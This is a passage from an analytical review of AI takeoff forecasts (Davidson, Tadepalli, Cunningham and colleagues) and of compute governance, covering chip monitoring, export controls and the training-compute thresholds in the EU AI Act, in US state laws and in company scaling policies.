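The last column is the least believable, because in the model people put AI to work as soon as it is capable. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high. He expects AI to take about ten years to go from actual use in 20% of economic tasks to use in over 95%, if people can make AGI safe.

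Davidson's dates have aged badly for a different reason. Growth of 10,000-fold in five years averages 6.3-fold a year, well below Crox's later figure of 10.7-fold. At Crox's rate, the largest run would cross the 10,000-fold gap in just under four years without any help from AI. Davidson had assumed that software efficiency doubled only every 2.5 years, a figure he took from Cotra and called conservative.

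If AGI needs a fixed 10³⁶ FLOP, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but makes AGI arrive sooner, because AI that can do a fifth of the work arrives earlier and helps develop AI that can do the rest. Lowering the requirement for AGI makes everything happen sooner. With a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff lasts 1.7 years and ends in 2033.

Davidson adjusted the model's output. He raised the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year by about ten percentage points, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump, and otherwise made takeoff about 30% longer to allow for delays not included in the model. His median stayed at three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years.

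### When research pays for more research

Davidson expects AI to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year. He reasons that training a model takes far more compute than running it, so whoever trains the first AGI can immediately run a huge number of copies.

Astral Codex Ten quotes Davidson's worked example. If 20,000 good researchers double software efficiency every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumes that ideas will be 100 times harder to find by the time AGI arrives, so a doubling will take 4 million researcher-years. He also assumes that training AGI took 10³² FLOP over four months. A tenth of that computing power could run 100 million copies at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second each. Dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million researchers gives a doubling time of about two weeks, which Davidson rounds up to a month.

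Whether the next doubling comes sooner or later depends on the returns to software R&D, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With fixed hardware, doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling also takes more effort than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/r). The time between doublings therefore changes by a factor of

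2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much effort as the last, but the workforce has doubled, so it takes 71% as long. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much effort, so the doubled workforce needs twice as long.

| r | Growth in effort per doubling | Change in doubling time | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4× | Twice as long | 85 years |
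| 0.8 | 2.4× | 19% longer | 2 years |
| 1 | 2× | None | 10 months |
| 1.25 | 1.7× | 13% shorter | 6 months |
| 2 | 1.4× | 29% shorter | 3 months |

Progress keeps accelerating without new chips if r is above 1, which is a software intelligence explosion, and slows down if r is below 1. The table also shows that the total time depends on how long the first doubling takes, as well as on r. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. They take about two years at an r of 0.8 if the first takes a month, but almost six years at an r of 1.25 if the first takes a year.

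These figures assume that AI does all the research, that extra researchers don't duplicate each other's work and that r stays constant. Davidson's model relaxes all three assumptions. As software approaches its physical limits, r falls towards zero by the same amount with each order of magnitude of improvement. If r starts at 2 with six orders of magnitude left, it reaches 1 after three, and progress then begins to slow.

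Davidson estimated r at 1.25 by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of spending on software research, though he called the spending figure shaky. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects other estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. The range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is above 1, but it depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If research effort grows 2.4-fold a year, roughly the recent growth in staff at AI companies, efficiency growth of 1.7-fold a year implies an r of 0.6, threefold growth implies 1.25, and tenfold growth implies 2.6.

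### From Davidson's model to AI 2027

In Davidson's 2023 model, chips and software improve while spending grows. Daniel Eth and Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), instead hold hardware fixed from the point at which AI has fully automated AI research, so effective compute can grow only through better algorithms. They compare how fast efficiency has doubled in several fields with the growth in research effort, and estimate that r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, is between 1 and 4. That range supports an explosion, but it comes from a period in which researchers also had more compute every year.

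Daniel Kokotajlo wrote most of the explanation of the framework in Davidson's companion post. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027 in 2025. AI 2027 forecasts the two halves of effective compute separately. Its compute forecast covers physical chips, including how many a leading company will have and how it will divide them between training, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Its takeoff forecast covers algorithms and uses the same kind of growth model as Eth and Davidson. Much of the acceleration in that forecast comes from AI with superhuman research taste, or skill at choosing what to investigate.

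In the AI Futures Project's current model, effective compute determines how much coding work AI can automate and how good its research taste is. These two factors, together with experiment compute, determine how fast software efficiency improves, and better software efficiency raises effective compute. Because progress also depends on experiment compute, a company in the model can't speed up research without limit just by running more AI researchers.

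### Running out of experiments

In Davidson's example, 100 million AI researchers do 100 million researchers' worth of work. But AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which uses chips. If the chips are already in use, extra researchers may have to wait.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how easily one can make up for a lack of the other. Suppose the two start out equally important and AI multiplies research labour 100-fold while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of zero, research doesn't speed up at all. With an elasticity of two-thirds, equivalent to Davidson's best guess for bottlenecks between tasks, it speeds up 3.3-fold and could never exceed fourfold, however much labour grew. With an elasticity of 2.5, it speeds up about 35-fold.

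Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on the staff and compute of four leading AI companies. In one specification, compute and labour were substitutes, so abundant AI labour could make up for scarce chips. The other specification accounts for the growing size of frontier models, on the assumption that researchers need to test ideas near the scale at which they will use them. In that specification, compute and labour were strong complements, so a shortage of chips would hold research back however many AI researchers there were.

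Compute and labour have grown together, so their effects are hard to separate in the data. The choice between the specifications therefore depends mostly on how large one thinks a useful experiment has to be.

One reply is that the second specification may not describe a software explosion. Frontier experiments have come to need more compute because frontier training runs have grown, but with fixed hardware those runs couldn't keep growing. Better algorithms would also let researchers train a model of a given capability with less compute, so the same chips could run more tests. The AI Futures Project's emphasis on research taste suggests another reply, that better researchers would waste fewer experiments. Neither reply shows that a company with a thousand times as many researchers could keep them all busy.

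In Davidson's 2023 model, experiment compute limits software research in the way that machinery limits other work, and he lists expensive experiments and months-long training runs among the things that could slow progress after AGI. Astral Codex Ten varied the model's settings and concluded that preventing an explosion takes a stronger bottleneck, or a heavier penalty for adding researchers, than real economies seem to show. But the model's "conservative" settings also prevented an explosion, even with those two inputs restored to their usual values. Data from ordinary economies may also be a poor guide to a company with 100 million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips.

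A separate difficulty is that many efficiency gains may depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue that most past gains appeared only because training runs grew. If so, researchers with fixed hardware couldn't get more gains of that kind. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues class as independent of scale come to about 9% a year. With research effort growing 2.4-fold a year, that implies an r of about 0.1, far too low for an explosion.

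This r is probably too low, because the experiments left out better data and many recent techniques. A company with fixed hardware could also get some scale-dependent gains by moving chips from other uses to its largest training run, but only until that run used all the company's chips. The objection therefore makes a short burst of software progress more plausible than a long one.

### A feedback loop below its threshold

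Cunningham and colleagues separate the feedback into two loops. In the first, past discoveries affect how hard the next ones are to make. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They measure the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

direct effect of past discoveries + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

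Suppose the direct effect is 0.2, and a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%. If a 1% gain in capability then raises the rate of improvement by 1%, the total is 0.7 and progress slows unless people keep adding staff or chips. If it raises the rate by 2%, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates. A shortage of people, experiment compute or data can weaken the effect of capability on the rate of improvement. The total can therefore start above 1 and later fall below it, so full automation of research doesn't guarantee an explosion.

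Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the model with Epoch AI's capabilities index. They found that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9% a point, judging by reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point multiplies research productivity by about 3.3 a year, and a 15% gain would multiply it by about seven.

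The team calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Also, if experiments take up most of its researchers' time, a company could write code much faster without making discoveries much faster. But the effect of each extra point has been growing, so the result doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects to the assumption in most of these models that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. The assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, Tadepalli defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much research a given amount of inference compute produces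 on those tasks.

An explosion then requires enough improvement in both efficiency and capability, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortfall in the other. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less compute, but the tasks people still have to do limit overall progress. Improving capability alone means a company spreads the same fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks.

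For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Both rates are in logarithmic units, and 0.86 corresponds to the 2.4-fold yearly growth in staff. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed for the next doubling.

He measures capability with METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. Using the time people took to complete METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Together with an assumption about how much the remaining human tasks slow research, this gives capability returns of 3.45.

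Each input is uncertain, so he drew 200,000 combinations from plausible ranges.

| | Baseline | Median | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | – | – | – | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. He thinks a more robust result is that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the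 fastest.

The baseline r of 1.07 averages very different estimates. Tadepalli's preferred source, *The Price of Progress*, estimates that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on difficult science questions falls 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Used alone, this estimate would give an r of 1.36. But some of the fall may come from distilling larger models, and that part would become harder to sustain if training runs stopped growing. Tadepalli also pools three estimates based on training, including the 9% a year from Gundlach and colleagues.

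Tadepalli's model leaves out training compute and experiment compute, which could change its conclusion. He measures research effort by staff alone, although OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold in two years, or about fourfold a year. If experiment compute grew at that pace and counted for half of research effort, effort would have grown about 3.1-fold a year, and the efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.8. With fixed chips, extra AI researchers would also increase only the staff half of research effort, so an explosion would require returns above 2, unless better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need.

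The two 2026 results are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now, when people still do much of the research. Tadepalli estimates whether it would eventually sustain itself if recent trends in software continued while staff and chips stayed fixed. The feedback could be too weak to sustain itself today and become strong enough later, as AI takes on more of the work. Tadepalli includes AI with superhuman research taste only as a gain in efficiency, and his model never reaches full automation, so it can't test the starting point that Eth and Davidson assume.

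## Compute as a lever for governments

In takeoff models, a shortage of chips can slow research even when AI systems do most of it. A government that controls the supply of chips would therefore have some influence over how fast AI advances and who advances it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the case for using that influence in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper's 19 authors, from OpenAI, GovAI and several universities, disagreed about which of the policies they described were desirable.

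### Why chips rather than data or ideas

If the most capable models need the most compute (P1), a government can monitor the models most likely to have new capabilities by monitoring large amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties of compute that make this monitoring practical.

Large-scale compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling and storage, and its owner needs permits and a large power supply. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, and the US government failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Very few companies make the chips. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet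 lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data centre GPUs.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute against the other inputs to AI, and against the trained model that comes out.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
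| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements. Quantifiability is limited because it is easy to calculate how much computing a cluster could do, but much harder to tell how much went into a particular model if the developer hasn't published the figure, as with GPT-4. Detectability is limited too, because a satellite photograph can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing. To learn that, a government needs the cooperation of the owner or the developer.

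The last column gives the paper's reason for recommending that governments act during training. A developer may need thousands of chips to train a model, but someone who steals a copy can run it on far fewer. Rules about use would then come too late for the most severe risks.

DeepMind's protein-folding model AlphaFold 2 used fewer than 10²³ FLOP, about a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. A government that monitors only the largest clusters would miss a specialised model of that size, even if it were dangerous.

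### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues describe three things a government could do with compute. The first is to see who is developing advanced AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about planned frontier training runs and the location and capacity of large clusters. Before that, officials typically learned of new models only after companies announced them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the order still showed such reporting to be workable, although nobody had tested whether the reports were accurate when a company had reason to mislead.

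Governments can also change who gets compute. The US National AI Research Resource, for example, gives academics computing power they couldn't otherwise afford. A more radical proposal is a compute reserve, which would buy most of the leading chips at market prices and release them gradually. If its managers judged that AI was advancing too fast, they might fill half of each order and hold back the rest for six months. But the stored chips would lose value as better ones appeared, and the managers would have enormous power over the industry.

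Manufacturers could help enforce rules on compute by designing chips to exchange data at full speed only with a fixed number of other approved chips. This would stop an owner from assembling a cluster large enough to train a frontier model efficiently, without restricting smaller uses. Sastry and colleagues call such technical enforcement highly speculative. They also warn that any mechanism for disabling chips remotely would be a target for attackers and open to abuse by governments.

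Their main safeguard is to exempt ordinary computing from the rules. They estimate that data centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Critics still worry about privacy, a few officials gaining too much control, and large companies using the rules to keep out competitors.

### Where the idea came from

Compute governance uses the same units as Open Philanthropy's compute-based forecasts. The documents show some connection between the two, but not that compute governance grew out of the forecasts.

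Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang as one of the first to point out compute's importance for governance. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published two years before Cotra's report, Hwang complained that many analyses of AI's effects on society had neglected hardware, and he examined the semiconductor supply chain and its geopolitics. Sastry and colleagues cite Ben Buchanan of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology for their list of inputs to AI. He described the "AI triad" of algorithms, data and compute in 2020.

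Export controls have another origin. Sastry and colleagues describe the American controls of October 2022 as an attempt to slow a rival's technological progress, especially in military technology. A government can have that aim without a view on when transformative AI will arrive.

Sastry and colleagues' paper is much more closely connected to Epoch AI, whose data it uses to show how fast training compute has grown. Lennart Heim, one of the paper's lead authors, also co-wrote the 2022 study of compute trends and helped found Epoch AI. The paper cites Cotra's 2020 report and Davidson's 2023 report only as examples of how to forecast AI capabilities, alongside Epoch AI's Direct Approach. Davidson also commented on a draft. The paper names no funder, but Open Philanthropy had paid for much of Epoch AI's work. Open Philanthropy therefore helped fund evidence for compute governance, whether or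 not its forecasts persuaded anyone to support the policy.

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a MIRI paper about whether governments could still restrain AI if they wanted to, uses Epoch AI's data on data centres and Ho's and Scher's estimates of efficiency growth.

The difference between the forecasts and the data matters because governing compute doesn't always require P4, the premise that forecasters can estimate how much compute a capability needs. A government can ask who owns the largest clusters without knowing when AGI will arrive. But to ban training runs above a certain size, it has to choose that size, which requires some version of P4.

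### From billing records to treaties

The simplest proposals rely on cloud companies, which already record the type of chip and the number of hours each customer uses. Ansari thinks these records can already be used for monitoring. Janet Egan and Heim suggest that providers keep a running total for each customer and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. Providers would also check who their largest customers are, as banks do. Ansari expects this to be feasible in the near term and sees coordination between providers as the main difficulty.

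A register of chips would extend this to hardware that companies own themselves. Manufacturers and sellers would report each transfer of an advanced chip, and auditors would check the entries. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to remove, and engineers haven't settled on a cheap way to add one. Barnett thinks it would be much easier to register new chips, which come from a handful of factories, than to find those already sold.

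Other proposals would have the chip itself report on its use. In one design, small security blocks on the chip count down an allowance of computation that the owner must renew. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. However, nobody has shown that such blocks would withstand a determined government. An international treaty would need on-chip mechanisms more than any others, but they are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough of the world's chips have the feature.

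Several researchers have nevertheless outlined treaties. Haydn Belfield proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Barnett builds on an agreement that Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. Countries would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, move all but small clusters into monitored data centres and let each other verify compliance. People could keep using existing models that weren't catastrophically dangerous.

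Supporters often compare chips to uranium, because both are hard to produce and inspectors can track them. Ansari concludes from nuclear inspections that equipment that reveals tampering may be good enough even if a skilled team could defeat it. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison fails in one important way. Someone who obtains a model's weights (its trained parameters) has already avoided the most expensive step, while a nuclear weapon design is not enough to build a weapon without the uranium.

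### US export controls in late 2026

Export controls are the most developed form of compute governance. The United States already required a licence to export advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to send them anywhere for a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) calls the Trump administration's most significant effort to regulate AI exports. The rule adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the list of countries. It also requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere that will give companies from the restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule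 Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials will decide applications case by case, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the new rule took effect on 19 November, though the department was still inviting comments.

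The limit is low for frontier training. At 30% utilisation, 750 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, roughly 1/250 of the compute used to train Grok 4.

The effect of export controls on governance is disputed. Sastry and colleagues report complaints that the controls cost American firms sales, led China to restrict exports of raw materials and gave it a stronger reason to make its own chips. Others reply that China was seeking independence long before October 2022. If the critics are right, the controls gradually make compute harder to govern, because a second supply chain would leave any one government with less influence over who gets chips.

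### Rising efficiency

A limit on training compute is useful only if models trained below it are safe. As algorithms improve, training a model with a given dangerous capability takes less compute, so the government has to keep lowering the limit. Barnett argues that small, unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough to train such a model, and that the approach would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough.

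The time available to governments depends on how fast efficiency grows. Barnett cites estimates of 3- to 60-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today. If chip performance and training time stayed the same, ten chips would be enough after about eight years at the slowest rate and a little over two at the fastest. Metering on the chips themselves would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. Even at threefold a year, the compute needed would fall 420- to 6,600-fold in that time.

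The fastest rate is probably the wrong one to use here, because Scher's 60-fold estimate describes catch-up progress, in which developers can learn from a stronger model's outputs. If a treaty had stopped everyone from training the dangerous model, they would have no such model to learn from. Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that many efficiency gains appear only as training runs grow, so a cap on compute might slow those gains. The decline would still continue, and AI systems that could do research might speed it up.

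Barnett's answer is to restrict research as well. Governments would limit work that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and might keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. He thinks this could be feasible because relatively few people can advance the frontier. But this plan gives up much of the original advantage of governing compute, because a limit on chips would depend on controlling algorithms and talent, which Sastry and colleagues rate much lower than chips.

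Barnett concedes that nobody knows how much efficiency growth or how many untracked chips would be too much, and sees this as a reason to act early. He recommends tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated and developing ways to monitor data centres, and says these steps would cost relatively little now. He also suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and having them rent computing power from large providers instead. That would make chips easier to track but also give those providers more of the power that worries critics of compute governance.

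### Who reaches a capability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) offers a partial reply. It distinguishes companies that spend heavily to advance the frontier, companies with smaller but still significant budgets, and people with very little compute, such as academics. A more efficient algorithm helps all three groups. It lets those with less compute reach capabilities that used to be out of range, but it also lets the largest spenders go further. As long as more compute keeps improving models, a new capability should therefore appear first at a company with a great deal of compute, where regulators can find it.

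The resulting delay is easy to estimate. If the leader uses k times as much compute as a follower whose compute stays fixed, and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the follower arrives

log k / log g

years later. With a thousandfold difference in compute, the delay is about six years if efficiency grows threefold a year and three years if it grows tenfold. Cheaper chips would shorten it. Providers of openly released models have often matched expensive ones within a year, as Fogelson and colleagues note, but they may be increasing their own compute and learning from the leaders' models.

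Sastry and colleagues accept the reply and conclude that compute controls may affect when people get a capability, and who gets it first, more than whether they get it. Society could use the delay to prepare, for instance by using the largest models to find and fix software flaws before people can exploit them with weaker models.

How much this helps depends on the danger. In computer security, attackers and defenders compete, so a defender with a better model may stay ahead even while attackers improve. But if a model can help someone make a pathogen, a more capable model elsewhere doesn't remove the threat. Fogelson and colleagues expect small developers to catch up wherever a capability has a ceiling. If they do, regulators would have to deal with many more developers or build controls into the hardware.

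The reply also depends on regulators being able to contain what the leader builds. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and that no country can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy of a model. If the leader's weights leaked, others could have the capability at once, without waiting for algorithms to improve.

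## Training-compute thresholds in law and company policy

The laws passed so far set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. A developer that crosses the threshold has to do extra work, such as testing the model for dangerous capabilities or reporting accidents, but the laws don't cap how much compute it may use. Some AI companies have used similar thresholds to decide when to re-test their own models.

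### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information about them to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones and therefore poses "systemic risk". The developer must then also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

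| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Revenue test | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ | None | In force |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | Over 10²³, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | None | Non-binding guidance |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁶ (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | None | Revoked January 2025 |
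| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10²⁶ | None | Never enforced; withdrawal announced May 2025, formally rescinded November 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for the fuller duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year | Takes effect January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 is a related measure that the table leaves out.

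The lower European figure, 10²³ FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission chose it because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data. The threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP may be general-purpose.

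California's law applies some duties to every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have more duties, including publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's legislature first adopted a threshold of over $100 million in compute costs for a single model, and later replaced it with California's revenue figure.

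On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the European rules. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) lists fines of up to 3% of global turnover, access to models for testing and orders to withdraw a model from the market. *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026) reports that the Commission sent requests for information in late August and was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies in October. The requests don't imply that any of the companies broke the law.

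### What counts towards the total

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Compute used to generate synthetic data counts even if the developer discards the data, but not if the data is publicly accessible. If a developer builds a model from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights also counts.

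Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training takes 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. But one trillion of those tokens are synthetic, selected as the best tenth of 10 trillion tokens that another 100-billion-parameter model generated. Generating all 10 trillion took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Including this brings the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. If the developer made the synthetic text public, it could leave out the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stay below the threshold.

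Developers can leave out several other kinds of compute:

- safety tests and other evaluations that don't improve the model
- research that helps only by teaching people something, including failed experiments
- the training of a separate model that scores outputs during reinforcement learning
- the training of the teacher model in distillation

The last exclusion matters most to forecasters, because a student model can nearly match a frontier model's performance and still be far below the threshold. Counting the teacher's compute would create a different problem, because a single large training run would put every small model distilled from it over the threshold.

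Developers calculate their own training compute. The Commission accepts any method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. That margin is wider than the 4% by which the imaginary model exceeds the threshold. Ansari points out in his paper on hardware governance that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check the reported figures.

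The compute-centric framing has directly shaped these counting rules. The guidelines offer Kaplan and colleagues' rule and the calculation from hardware, the same two methods that Epoch AI uses. Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, two of Epoch AI's founders, co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre. California's shorter definition covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but doesn't mention synthetic data.

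### One model under the EU rule

Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Austrian regulator RTR reached the same estimate, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Even if the estimate is 30% too high, the model is well above the threshold, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk.

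A developer starting such a run today would have to estimate its compute in advance and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it would exceed the threshold, possibly before training began. Meta released this model in 2024, before the rules applied, so it has until August 2027 to comply. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt the model, because the Act's open-source exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk.

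Meta could contest the classification. Its best argument would be that the model is no longer among the most advanced, since Grok 4 used about 13 times as much training compute. Meta would have to supply the evidence, such as benchmark scores, and the extra duties would apply while the Commission decided. It couldn't argue that its safeguards had made the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none.

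A company that fine-tunes the model becomes responsible for the modified version if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company modifies another systemic-risk model and cannot know or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies that modify a very large model may therefore face a stricter limit if its developer keeps the training compute secret.

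### Re-testing after a rise in effective compute

AI companies have used effective compute to decide how often to test a model during development. Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI promised in its draft Preparedness Framework, published that December, to run tests after any increase of more than twofold or a major algorithmic breakthrough.

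At the 10.7-fold yearly growth given in Crox's review, effective compute doubles in about three and a half months and quadruples in seven. Keeping these promises would therefore have meant testing frontier models a few times a year.

A trigger based on effective compute has an advantage over a legal threshold in FLOP because it accounts for better algorithms. But the company has to measure how much those algorithms help, which depends on the task. If OpenAI had measured effective compute by pre-training loss, the trigger might not have applied to GPT-5, whose training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but it probably would have applied if OpenAI had used science and mathematics benchmarks.

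Both companies have since moved towards judging capability directly. Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept the fourfold trigger but limited it to domains relevant to the risks, and added a second trigger for six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Version 3.0, from February 2026, is a complete rewrite built around Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as agents and updates that increase capability enough. It requires safeguards when a model reaches the High or Critical capability level.

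A company can make this change more easily than a government can. It can test its own models whenever it likes, while a regulator first has to find out which models exist.

### A first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for legal thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They argue that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can calculate it with little effort, and that outsiders can check it to some extent. A developer also knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, when there is no model to test yet.

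They see the threshold as an "initial filter", a phrase that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adopts in its own treaty proposals. In their view, a model above the line should be reported and studied more closely, and the results, rather than compute alone, should determine what safeguards it needs. The European rule mostly works this way, since a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below the line. But crossing the line also places the full set of duties on the developer until a challenge succeeds.

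The argument for thresholds relies much less on the compute-centric framing than a forecast does. A regulator only needs most of the worrying models to be above the threshold and the total number above it to be manageable. It doesn't need to know to within a factor of ten how much compute a dangerous capability requires.

### When compute stops tracking risk

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, doubts that compute correlates with risk well enough to serve even as a filter. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She argues that the relationship is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Better data, fine-tuning and techniques applied when the model runs can make a small model more capable than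 a larger, older one.

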